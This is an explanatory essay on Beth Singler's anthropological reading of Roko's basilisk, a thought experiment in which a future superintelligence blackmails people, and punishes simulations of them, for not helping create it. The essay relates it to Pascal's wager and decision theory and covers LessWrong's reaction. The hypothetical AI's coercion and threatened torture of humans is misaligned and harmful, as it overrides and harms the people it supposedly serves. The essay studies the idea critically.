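# Beth Singler's reading of Roko's basilisk as implicit religion

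## The article, the thought experiment and the idea of implicit religion

*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* is an article by the anthropologist Beth Singler about a thought experiment that alarmed an internet forum in 2010. In the thought experiment, a future superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Singler argues that the idea draws on older religious arguments, even though it came from an avowedly atheist forum, and that expectations of such an AI can count as implicit religion. The term comes from Edward Bailey, an Anglican priest and scholar of religion, who used it for secular commitments that can be studied as religion even though the people who hold them do not call them religious.

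### What Roko posted

The forum was LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people improve their reasoning. Much of the discussion concerned AI. Users took seriously the prospect of a "singularity", which usually means a predicted moment when AI advances beyond human control or understanding. Some gave money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research organisation with close ties to the forum, in the hope that it would help the singularity turn out well.

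A user named Roko was writing for these donors. The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* is hostile to LessWrong throughout, but it quotes part of the post and gives the sequence of events. On 22 July 2010 Roko wrote about people who wanted to give the institute everything they could, and whose partners sometimes threatened to leave them over the money. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which includes the basilisk.

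The AI in the post is benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they had thought further and made moral progress. Roko asked how an AI with that goal would behave, and assumed it would be a utilitarian, choosing whatever gave the best balance of good over harm across everyone. More than 150,000 people die every day. If the AI could prevent those deaths, starting one year earlier would save about 55 million lives, and the suffering of some donors who gave too little would seem small in comparison. So the AI would have a motive to frighten people into paying to create it sooner.

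The AI does not exist yet. By the time it does, potential donors will have either given money or not, and hurting them will change nothing. Roko used decision theory to get around this problem. In its later account of the affair, LessWrong explains the idea with two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will exist later. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read Bob's source code, so she knows this before anyone has built him, and if she is certain that someone will build him, she seems to have a reason to pay. In an acausal threat like this one, the agent making the threat cannot physically affect you now, and the threat works only because you can predict what that agent would do.

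The outcome then depends on whether Bob would carry out his threat. An agent that follows causal decision theory, the standard account, considers only what its action will cause. It would gain nothing by punishing a past decision, and Alice, reading the code, would see that and keep her money. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, under which an agent treats its own choice as linked to the choice of anyone who models it accurately. Roko claimed that an agent following timeless decision theory could make the threat credible.

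Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted" to punish potential donors who knew about existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity) but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. People who ignored the subject would enjoy "a world of fun and plenty", while for a large share of those already trying to help, "say, the least generous half", the same world would be "a living hell".

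The threat applies only to people who know about the idea. It cannot influence anyone who has never heard of it, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing the ignorant. Roko added that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they would be better able to simulate its reasoning. By this logic, reading the post left a reader worse off. The idea's name reflects this supposed danger. A commenter compared the post to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which certain images harm whoever sees them, and in early 2011 another user coined "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

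An AI that arrives in two hundred years will find no living donors to punish. The usual solution is for the AI to simulate each person from whatever data survives and punish the copy. This deters the original only if they regard the copy's pain as their own, a view of personal identity that had support on the forum. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the AI in the post simulates people, first to predict their behaviour and then to punish the simulation for it. The account on LessWrong doesn't mention copies of the dead, and the core paragraph that both sites quote concerns "current existential risk reducers", who are apparently still alive to suffer. The copies probably come from Roko's post, but the argument needs them only if the AI arrives after the people it would punish have died.

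Roko also offered a way out, which explains the odd title. Under one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket and firmly resolves to donate the winnings will, in some branch, have donated a fortune. His larger conclusion was that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values, because it might punish the people trying to reduce the risk. In the comments he asked for a different goal that would rule out using "negative incentives" on them.

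Singler's summary of the thought experiment, written for a conference in 2016, describes the mechanism correctly: the AI punishes on utilitarian principles, it reaches the dead through simulations, and merely knowing about it exposes you to punishment. Her summary differs from Roko's version in four places, some of which matter for the comparison with religion.

In her summary, Singler calls the AI "hypothetical, but inevitable", a phrase that also appears in *Roko's basilisk*. Roko wrote "if a positive singularity does occur", and he later put the chance of harm at about 1 in 500. Singler also says the AI would punish those who failed to help it, which seems to include most of humanity, whereas in Roko's post the threat was to informed people who gave too little. She doesn't mention that he was arguing against building such an AI. A reader of the summary alone could mistake the post for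 an appeal for funds, and Singler reports that some members dismissed it as one.

The remaining difference is that Singler calls the AI itself the "Singularity". In Roko's text, as LessWrong points out, the singularity is an event, an explosion of machine intelligence, and the AI that comes out of it is a "singleton". The wording of the published abstract is more careful, with the AI only "sometimes known as" the Singularity. The difference matters little, because the singleton in Roko's post is plainly a being with a will, which has purposes, makes commitments and hands out punishment.

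### What Bailey meant by implicit religion

*The Anglican Sense of “Implicit Religion”*, by Timothy Jenkins, who supervised Singler's doctorate, traces the concept to Bailey's experience of pastoral duty in the parish. An Anglican priest has this duty, in principle, to everyone who lives there, including the many who never come to church. Scholars in the late 1960s were arguing over secularisation, the decline of religion in modern societies, and Bailey wanted a way to ask what people who seemed to have no religion lived by. Bailey recalled in *Implicit Religion?* (2012) that "implicit religion" replaced an earlier term, "secular religion", in 1969.

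Bailey's *Implicit Religion*, a short entry in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, gives three definitions, which can overlap: commitments, integrating foci, and "intensive concerns with extensive effects". The entry has no worked example, but a lifeboat volunteer who would describe herself as not religious could illustrate all three. Her commitment is the promise she keeps even when that is hard, as when she leaves a warm bed in January to help a stranger's yacht. The lifeboat station is an integrating focus if she arranges the rest of her life around it, including where she lives, who her friends are and which jobs she turns down. The third definition fits if her strong feeling that nobody should be left to drown also governs how she votes, how she brings up her children and what she thinks a good death is.

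Her lifeboat work has no clergy or creed, and she did not take it up in order to have a faith, so it would be strange to call it a religion in the ordinary sense. Bailey uses the term "implicit religion" to counter the habit of equating religion with specialised institutions, beliefs that people can state, and conscious intentions. Someone can have an implicit religion without knowing it, so she could have one even though she denies it.

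The line between saying that a scholar can usefully study the lifeboat crew with the tools of religious studies and saying that the crew has a religion is less firm than it first looks. Bailey leans toward the second claim when he gives credence to the popular opinion that "everybody has a religion of some sort", an unconscious core to a person's way of life. If everybody has one, then LessWrong's users do, but so do their critics, and finding implicit religion on the forum would tell us little about it. Singler needs the first, more modest claim, and needs it to identify something particular about the forum.

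Bailey's own findings complicate the reading of the basilisk as implicit religion. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Implicit Religion*, quotes the conclusion he drew from three studies of contemporary society. For most people, he wrote, religion is "dimensional" and will probably stay that way, meaning that it has a wide influence on their lives but is not "relational, with specific power". He was describing a diffuse background to life, closer to the lifeboat volunteer's sense of duty than to a bargain with a mighty being. The basilisk is relational and has specific power, so it differs from what Bailey found in his studies. His definitions are still wide enough to include it, and he was generalising about most people, so a small group of futurists could well be an exception.

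The donors fit Bailey's definitions more easily. People have a commitment with extensive effects if they donate so much money to avert the end of the world that their partners threaten to leave. A scholar who applied the definitions to the summer of 2010 might well start with the donors and treat the punishing AI as secondary.

### The article and its three strands

Singler came to this material from the study of new religious movements. Her CV lists an undergraduate thesis on modern Pagan witchcraft, a master's thesis on the Pro-Ana movement (online communities that promote anorexia), and a doctorate on the New Age idea of Indigo Children, who are believed to have special spiritual gifts. The titles of the first two include the phrases "Inventing Religion" and "Creating Religion". She was used to studying groups whose status as religions was open to question, and to encountering them online.

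In February 2016 she joined a project on human identity and "nearly human machines" at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, where her work included fieldwork among AI technologists. The basilisk paper was the first research from the project. She presented it that May in Canterbury at the Denton conference, the annual conference on implicit religion that Bailey had started. Two months later she presented a related paper in Oxford, titled "LessWrong = Less Religious?".

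The article then appeared in *Implicit Religion*, a journal Bailey also founded, as part of the special issue *Artificial Intelligence and Religion*. Singler edited the issue and wrote two of its six articles. The volume is dated 2017, though her CV gives 2018. Given this setting, it is a little surprising that *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites nothing by Bailey. It does cite earlier scholarship on the same theme, such as Robert Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* and an article by Olivier Masson on transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology. About two thirds of the references are forum comments, Reddit threads, wiki pages, blogs and press articles, as one would expect of digital ethnography, the study of a community through its life online.

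The abstract sets out three strands. The first is the thought experiment's debt to older forms of religious argument, and the title points to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is prudent to live as though God exists, as the main candidate. Showing a debt takes more than showing a likeness, since two arguments can be similar because both deal with large stakes and uncertain evidence, without either having borrowed from the other. The second strand is the community's reaction, including Yudkowsky's decision to delete the post and ban the topic. The third is the claim about implicit religion, which Singler locates in expectations about the Singularity "as a being with agency", so general enthusiasm for technology is not enough to make her case.

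Singler thinks the three are worth putting together because they appear in a setting that seems secular. Many people regard AI as a secular field because it is technical, and the communities she studied say they aim to perfect human rationality. They contrast that aim with religion, which they deride, and with the purposes of "Goddists", a dismissive word for believers. In 2016 she described this as moral boundary making, in which a group marks itself off from others, in this case the rational from the religious. If such a group produces an argument that includes a judging, all-powerful being, the boundary between the rational and the religious is not where the group thinks it is.

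She also told the 2016 conference that her paper would not debate whether the basilisk argument is logical or valid, just as an anthropologist who studies a prophecy does not usually try to find out whether it will come true. Showing that the argument fails, as most of LessWrong thought it did, would not refute her thesis, because people can inherit a religious form of reasoning and use it badly. A resemblance to religion is also not evidence that the argument is wrong. Any comparison with Pascal or with hell still depends on an accurate account of what Roko wrote.

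## The form of the argument: Pascal's wager, judgement and salvation

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician and philosopher, described his wager in notes that editors published after his death as the *Pensées*. He assumes that reason cannot settle whether God exists. But a person has to live either as if God exists or as if he doesn't, so nobody can decline to bet: "It is not optional. You are embarked." Philosophers usually present the choice as a table.

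| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Live as though God exists | Infinite gain | Finite cost |
| Live as though God does not exist | Finite outcome, or infinite loss in versions with hell | Finite gain |

The expected value of a row is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the probability that God exists is p, the top row is worth p times infinity, minus a finite loss, and this total is infinite for any p above zero. The bottom row is finite at best. So it is prudent to live as though God exists, even for someone who thinks God very unlikely.

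Pascal's calculation relies on the gain, "an infinity of an infinitely happy life", and hell plays no part in it. Popular versions often rely on hell instead. According to an article about the basilisk on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, the only possible case that should worry anybody is that of the mistaken unbeliever, who has "literally hell to pay". This version is much closer to the basilisk than Pascal's, because Roko's AI threatens people without promising them any reward.

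### The basilisk as a wager

The same kind of table works for the basilisk, with an extra row.

| | The punishing AI comes to exist | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Know about it and help | Cost of helping | Cost of helping |
| Know about it and do not help | Severe punishment | No loss |
| Never hear of it | No loss | No loss |

Nobody can choose the last row, since anyone weighing the choice has already heard of the AI. All the entries are finite. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the cost is much greater than in Pascal's wager, because the donor has to put every spare penny into one cause, and the punishment seems enormous but not infinite.

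Pascal's wager gives the same advice at any probability above zero because its stakes are infinite, but with finite stakes the advice depends on the probability. To illustrate with invented numbers that neither Roko nor Singler used, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI that will inflict a harm of a billion units on anyone who knew about it and did not help. Suppose also that helping means giving money, a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss from not helping is a billion divided by a million, or 1,000 units, so it is better to help. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected loss from not helping would be 0.001 units, and it would be better to keep the money.

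Roko's own estimate of 1 in 500 makes his argument even less like Pascal's. At those odds, helping is worthwhile if the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as the sacrifice of helping, and people who buy fire insurance reason in much the same way.

Now add a second AI, just as likely as the first, that inflicts the same harm on people who *did* help.

| | Expected loss with the first AI only | Expected loss with both |
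|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 1,001 |
| Do not help | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The usual reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection, which holds that the same argument supports belief in rival gods. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie added that the one saving church might turn out to be that of the Mormons or the worshippers of Kali. There might also be a god who punishes people for taking up religion as a bet. If several gods offer infinite rewards, every option with some chance of earning one has infinite expected value, so the calculation cannot choose between them. Yudkowsky raised this objection against the basilisk in the original discussion, according to *Roko's basilisk*, and by 2020 Roko was making it himself.

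With finite numbers, a small difference in probability can defeat the objection. In the table, not helping is better by only 1 unit, assuming the two AIs are equally likely. If the probability of the AI that punishes non-helpers is higher by more than one in a billion, helping is the better choice again. A defender of the basilisk therefore needs only a slight reason to think that AI more likely, and Roko had offered one, since an AI that wants to exist sooner has a motive to threaten people who might delay it.

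An AI's reasons for punishing the people who helped it are harder to see, but some are possible. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer tortures the last humans because it hates humanity for its own tortured existence. An AI with different goals might also want to deter people from funding its competitors. Nobody knows enough about the motives of future AIs to rank these possibilities, let alone to within one part in a billion, so nobody can use the calculation to decide what to do. Pascal thought that people who examined the rival religions in detail would see that Christianity was different, but nobody can examine an AI that doesn't exist yet.

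### Judgement, resurrection and hell

The wager is only a way of choosing under uncertainty. Other parts of the basilisk, such as the coming judge and the punishment of the dead, have parallels in eschatology, the teaching about last things.

The most useful comparison comes from the religion scholar Robert Geraci, whose article *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares popular science by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and establish a purified kingdom where those people live for ever in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to free people from bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die, by moving their minds into machines to live for ever as software. Both groups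 of writers treat the outcome as inevitable, although almost all the modern ones reject God.

The AI in Roko's basilisk acts as a judge. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* calls it an "all-powerful being" and raises the possibility that we already live in a simulation where it punishes or rewards us. The article adds that the AI isn't deliberately vengeful. But its judgement isn't just in the way that believers expect God's to be. Roko conceded that the punishment "would be unjust", because it is meant to deter people, regardless of what they deserve. Moravec and Kurzweil, as Geraci describes them, imagine machines that rescue people without judging them.

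The basilisk's treatment of death closely matches that of the writers Geraci discusses. Singler (2016), in *Don't Read This Post*, wrote of punishment "even after your physical death". Moravec and Kurzweil expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them in fine detail. They hold that the replica will be as good as the original, because a person is a pattern in the brain that can run on something else. The basilisk needs the same assumption to punish people who have died, and a machine that could resurrect them into paradise could also resurrect them for torture.

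The parallel with eternal torment is weaker. In a 2019 summary, Singler described the punishment as potentially eternal and as extending to people who had died before the AI existed. But Roko's own phrase, "a living hell", is an everyday expression that doesn't specify a duration, so the idea of eternal punishment may have been added in the retelling.

Apocalyptic writers often reserve the new world for a small number of righteous people, and tend to count themselves among them. In Roko's post, by contrast, most of humanity is safe, and the only people in danger are among those already trying to help.

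Donors also earn safety through works, since they escape punishment by giving enough. In her 2019 summary, Singler mentions a possible comparison with indulgences, which medieval Christians bought to reduce the punishment for their sins. Pascal, by contrast, was a Jansenist, and Jansenists believed that God had already chosen the few who would be saved. When he told unbelievers to take holy water and have masses said, he hoped that the habit would lead them to believe. The AI in Roko's post needs money rather than belief, so it would not matter whether a donor gave grudgingly or devoutly.

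A deeper difference is that ignorance protects people from the basilisk, while Pascal's readers are "embarked" whether or not they have heard of the wager. The contrast isn't absolute, because some Christian theologians hold that God excuses people who never had the chance to hear the gospel. Even so, missionaries think of preaching as a kindness, whereas telling someone about Roko's argument would harm them if the argument worked.

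Believers don't think God's existence depends on their donations, but the AI judge will exist only if people build it. One forum comment, *Suddenly I find myself confused. Why is this acausal?*, turns this into a simpler threat, in which people deliberately build an AI that punishes non-builders because they fear that someone else will build it first and that it will then punish them. This arms race requires no reasoning about threats from the future.

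The God of the apocalypses can send prophets to warn people, but the AI in Roko's version cannot send anyone a message. Its victims have to deduce the threat for themselves, so the threat is only as strong as their deduction. *Roko's basilisk* compares bargaining with such an AI to prayer, but people who pray usually believe that God exists and can hear them now.

### The source in decision theory

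The acausal threat has a well-documented origin outside religion in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices very accurately. You face an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box, and you can take both or only the closed one. The being has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

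Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way taking both leaves you $1,000 better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe how evidential decision theory supports taking only the closed box. If you do that, the being very probably predicted it, so you can expect $1 million. If the being is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

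Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also recommends taking one box. An accurate predictor has in effect already run your reasoning, so you should choose as though you were deciding both its prediction and your own action. LessWrong illustrates the theory's appeal with a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Someone playing against an exact copy of herself knows they will both make the same move, so she does better to cooperate. Causal decision theory treats the two choices as independent and therefore recommends defecting.

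In Roko's scenario, the AI takes the place of the person choosing between the boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the donor takes the place of the predictor. Punishing someone who didn't pay uses up some of the AI's resources and cannot bring in the money, just as leaving the $1,000 behind cannot fill the closed box. But if donors can predict the AI accurately, they will have paid an AI that would punish them for not paying. The argument therefore works only if a human being can predict a mind far more capable than their own.

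The step from prediction to blackmail was also available before Roko's post. Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (March 2010) sets out a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a Singularity Institute workshop. A blackmailer threatens to expose the Countess of Rectitude's affair with Baron Chastity. If he can credibly commit to exposing it, she generally pays, and he never has to carry out the threat. Armstrong then supposes that the blackmailer is the Baron himself, who would suffer just as badly from the exposure. Replacing the Countess with a donor and the Baron with a future AI gives most of the basilisk argument without any religious content.

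The standard reply to the basilisk comes from the same body of theory. A threat is useful only against someone who might give in. If the Countess would never pay, and the Baron knows it, he gains nothing by committing to ruin them both. Likewise, an AI gains nothing by threatening people who ignore acausal threats. Yudkowsky gave this answer within hours of the post, adding that people should still accept acausal bargains that benefit both sides.

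Yudkowsky added another objection in 2014, which LessWrong quotes. The AI would prefer to have people believe the threat and pay, and then not to carry it out. A donor would therefore need very strong evidence that the AI was not bluffing, and Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

Refusing blackmail as a rule is risky, because a blackmailer may misjudge the victim and carry out the threat. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who has criticised Yudkowsky's later work, describes the conventional view that it is sometimes better to be irrational, with blackmail as his first example. On this view, it helps to be known as someone who refuses, even if refusing is a mistake once the threat has been made. Updateless decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's theory, avoids this conflict by having the agent choose the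 best general policy and stick to it. LessWrong acknowledges that nobody has fully formalised this theory or worked out exactly what an equilibrium without blackmail would be, so the reply is a good reason to disregard the basilisk but not a proof against it.

Refusal doesn't answer Pascal's wager, because ignoring the wager doesn't make God any less likely to exist. The probabilities stay the same whatever a person chooses. With the basilisk, a firm refusal removes the AI's reason for making the threat and so lowers the probability of punishment. The many-gods objection applies to both arguments, but this reply to blackmail applies only to Roko's, so Roko did more than replace God with an AI.

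### Likeness and debt

Singler has described the basilisk's connection with religion more strongly in some places than in others. Her 2016 abstract refers to its "similarities" with theological arguments. The abstract of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* calls the connection a "debt", and she told The Last Word on Nothing that an explicitly secular community was "adopting religious categories". The similarities are real, if uneven, but they amount to a debt only if religion influenced Roko's argument.

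In the published extracts from his post, Roko does not cite Pascal or say that he was thinking of a sermon about hell. Such an acknowledgement would be the simplest evidence of influence and would leave little to argue about. The reference list of Singler's article includes the post but no text by Pascal. Some forum members noticed the likeness, but that shows how readers understood the argument, and Roko may have had something else in mind.

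Another sign that Roko's argument inherited its form from religion would be a feature that makes sense in a religious story but has no purpose in the argument. Few features fit this description. The AI is benevolent because Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's plan for a benevolent AI, and it spares the ignorant because a threat can't deter people who don't know about it. The best candidate may be the choice of punishment over reward, since a promised reward could motivate donors just as well. But Yudkowsky's workshop had been studying blackmail, which explains the choice at least as well as religious inheritance does.

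Comparing cultures could also help, as Geraci does with Japan. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci takes this as evidence that religious surroundings affect what people expect of machines, and that the Western apocalyptic story is one of several possibilities. The argument is reasonable for whole cultures, but it can't establish much about a single forum post, and nobody seems to have looked for an equivalent of the basilisk in a community with a different religious background.

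The most promising evidence is the history of the idea that a good enough copy of a dead person *is* that person. Moravec published it in 1988. According to Geraci, transhumanist groups such as the Extropy Institute drew explicitly on Moravec and similar writers. Yudkowsky frequented the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s, and *Roko's basilisk* traces LessWrong's view of personal identity to discussions there. Roko could have picked up the idea on LessWrong without thinking about Christianity.

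The link between Moravec and religion is the weak one. Geraci calls such beliefs "the result of" pervasive Judaeo-Christian ones, but he argues for this mainly from the parallels, and he admits that nobody could have predicted mind uploading from a study of ancient Christianity. Materialism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, could also lead to the idea of uploading. If a mind is a pattern in physical matter, then copying the pattern might copy the person, whatever anyone believes about the resurrection. Still, the idea of raising the dead by simulation is more likely to have come from religion than anything else in the basilisk.

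No comparable line of influence runs from Pascal's theology to Roko, but there may be one through mathematics, because philosophers often describe the wager as the first formal application of decision theory, which Roko was drawing on. If he took anything from Pascal, it was probably the method of weighing outcomes by their probabilities, which people have long used without thinking about God.

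## What the forum's members said and did

Singler began her project more than five years after Roko's post, so she worked mainly from an archive. In 2019 she described her method on LessWrong as "lurking", which means reading a forum without posting in it. She kept its members anonymous apart from Yudkowsky, who speaks publicly on these subjects. Because he had deleted Roko's post, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* cites RationalWiki's copy of it and a screenshot there of one of his replies. It also cites two 2015 Reddit threads from a separate forum about the basilisk, whose users may never have belonged to LessWrong. This material doesn't include readers who posted nothing, whether they were frightened or indifferent.

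### The ban and the publicity

Yudkowsky wrote at least two replies. In one, which LessWrong reproduces, he called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capitals, not to think about being blackmailed by superintelligences in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive. He wrote that he was banning the post so that it wouldn't give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a reason to carry out the blackmail.

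Singler opened her 2016 abstract with a different reply, in which Yudkowsky claimed that the original post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He thought this was reason enough to end the discussion even if the ideas were false, "which is hopefully the case", and he finished with "KILLTHREAD", a command from an older AI mailing list called SL4. Singler says this reply came four hours after the post. But her article dates it to 24 July, the day after Roko posted, and its wording implies that the ban already existed, so the four-hour figure may apply to the other reply.

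Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments. He apparently did not ban Roko, who deleted his own account soon afterwards. *Roko's basilisk* quotes Roko as later writing, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas."

The ban on the topic lasted about five years. Rob Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015), told members that it was no longer in effect. It had already loosened by November 2014, when the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk and members discussed it on LessWrong in a 234-comment thread called *Todays xkcd*. One member joked that anyone who posted about the basilisk would be doomed to a universe where "every other damn post is about the Basilisk". Another wanted a page explaining what members actually thought of the idea.

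The forum's members had reason to want their own account of the affair, because outsiders had been explaining it for them. A few months after the deletion of Roko's post, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote that the forum was censoring "this one evil idea" and added, "Yes they really do believe that." RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. In July 2014 the magazine Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Singler attributes the idea's fame to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

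In spring 2016 a member who posts as ingres (2016) surveyed LessWrong's users and the "diaspora" who had moved to related sites, and received 3,083 responses. Of those who said where they had read the basilisk argument, only 20% named Roko's own post, and almost as many named RationalWiki.

Yudkowsky explained his reaction on Reddit in 2014. He admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He wrote that he was shocked because Roko believed he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture people, and had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky had never thought Roko's version was right, but he feared that "some unknown variant" might work. Since nobody would benefit from hearing about it, he saw no reason to take the risk.

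The replies from 2010 support most of this. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on the blackmail knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do "extremely evil things", and the word "hopefully" doesn't suggest that he had ruled the danger out. In the comments on Bensinger's article, one sceptic argued that Yudkowsky must have found the argument plausible enough to be scared by it, and that a forum about AI safety should have discussed such a flaw openly. The first claim seems a fair reading of the 2010 comments, though the ban could still have been a precaution. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk, and it is little evidence about anyone else on the forum.

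### How much distress there was

The evidence of distress from 2010 is thin. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had been worried "to the point of having terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky made a claim about "at least some readers" but gave no names or numbers. A commenter on Bensinger's article described a man who had been "hideously upset" and was prone to anxiety and obsession, but this man could be the person Roko meant.

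The story grew as people retold it. The Observer reported a rumour that one reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, and by 2021 an online encyclopedia said Yudkowsky had stated that "some readers" had suffered them. The Last Word on Nothing wrote that "otherwise-credible people" insisted the threat was real, and cited the deletion as its evidence. The LessWrong user Gwern thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously, and found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected without knowing any such people.

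The 2016 survey had a section on Roko's basilisk. About 5% of those who answered thought Roko's argument was correct, 23% thought it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 72% rejected it. When asked the longest they had ever worried about the basilisk, 47% said never and another 47% said an hour or less. Ninety-three people, about 6%, said they had worried for a day or more. Thirteen of them had worried for at least a month, including four who had worried for years.

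These figures are poor evidence of how members reacted in July 2010. People badly upset by the post might have left long before the survey, and others may have been too embarrassed to admit they had worried, after years of mockery. Some of the 5% were probably joking or careless, since a few people in any survey will agree to almost anything. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that the basilisk terrified the forum as a whole. Bailey's definition of implicit religion as "intensive concerns with extensive effects" might fit the four people who worried for years, but it doesn't fit a worry that ended within an hour.

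### The boundary with religion

Singler's argument about boundary making depends less on how many people were afraid. It requires only that members define rationality against religion, as they do when they deride "Goddists", and that religious forms of argument also appear in their own reasoning. She reported in 2019 that some members had noticed this at the time. Several compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager, and some said they had already heard about it in Sunday school, referring to the God who punishes sinners.

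Among people who regard religion as a model of bad reasoning, the Sunday school remark is a way of rejecting an argument, and it places the basilisk outside the community's boundary. The remark is therefore good evidence that members were drawing a boundary, as Singler says, but it counts against the idea that the community had returned to religious thinking without noticing. Bensinger defended the same boundary by rejecting the religious comparison itself, and blamed some of the misreporting on a "temptation to round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope".

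Singler also cites the 2016 survey for members' religious backgrounds. Of those who answered, 84.2% held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without religious affiliations or beliefs. This implies that about 70% had some religion in the family, so many members could have learned about judgement and hell at home.

The survey does not show whether respondents carried religious ideas from their families into their thinking about AI. They were self-selected and took part six years after the post, and only about 13% of those who answered the question about reading LessWrong were regular readers. Religious families are also not always devout. In an earlier survey, a third of respondents described their families as "lukewarm" theists.

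The public 2016 dataset would allow a better test. It covers both family religion and the basilisk, so a researcher could check whether people from religious families worried about the basilisk more than others did. A clear difference would be some evidence of inheritance. Finding none would be only weak evidence against it, because people from secular families also grow up around stories of hell.

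### Indulgences and tithes

Once the basilisk was well known, critics accused its promoters of using fear to raise money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Singler compared donations made out of such fear with indulgences, but indulgences were sold, and nobody has identified anyone who used the basilisk to solicit donations. Bensinger complained that reports of the basilisk as a fundraising argument never gave an example of anyone using it that way. When a commenter objected in 2010 that threats of torture would send a mob to storm the institute, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

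The survey offers a little support for the suspicion. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, and so were people who had ever worried about it. But the believers' gifts totaled $6,601, about 5% of all donations, which is roughly their share of the respondents. The most common gift among the worriers was ten dollars, a small amount for someone trying to avoid torture. According to the analysis of the survey, a general concern about AI could explain both the worry and the donations.

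Singler's other comparison is about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible with the resources available. Its membership overlaps with LessWrong's. People who take its best-known pledge promise to give at least 10% of their income, until they retire, to whichever organisations can do the most good with it. The pledge isn't legally binding, and members can choose whether to report exactly how much they give. Singler calls it "a form of secular tithing" that begins with a verbal ritual.

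The tithe is a closer match than the indulgence. A tithe is a tenth, and nothing in the reasoning about doing the most good leads to that fraction, so it might be left over from a religious source. It could also be just a convenient round number. Either way, the pledge has no connection with the basilisk. Donors don't have to think about AI, and they pledge far less than all of their disposable income, which was the standard in Roko's post.

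### The AI as a mind

Members, like Roko, mostly used "Singularity" for an event, but the claim about implicit religion depends on their having expected it "as a being with agency". In the 2016 survey, ingres asked when the singularity would occur and later noted that the question needed a definition. Even David Auerbach, whose Slate article was hostile, distinguished the event from the being when he wrote that for many members the singularity "brings about the machine equivalent of God itself".

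Singler is right that members treated the AI that would come out of this event as an agent. The word "agent" proves little by itself, since in AI research it means any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, including a chess program. Yudkowsky's angry reply is stronger evidence, because he wrote of superintelligences considering whether to blackmail the reader, which credits them with attention to particular people as well as with goals.

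The members' relationship to the AI is less like worship. Yudkowsky wanted people to refuse the blackmailer, and Roko wanted engineers to give the AI a different goal, whereas believers don't usually think they can choose God's character. But a religion can have demons as well as gods. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) quotes a respondent who thought the basilisk presented "a sort of 'Rational Devil'" to go with the superintelligent AI's "Rational Messiah", and who found this religious pattern "silly and mildly off-putting".

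In 2019 Singler suggested why such an agent frightens people. She proposed that AI causes anxiety as "mind out of place", because people perceive a mind where they don't expect one. The phrase adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as "matter out of place", by which shoes are dirty on a dining table but not on the floor. Singler also drew on anthropological work about liminal beings, which fall between established categories, as ghosts do between the living and the dead. The basilisk similarly confuses past, present and future, since it seems to act now although it does not exist yet.

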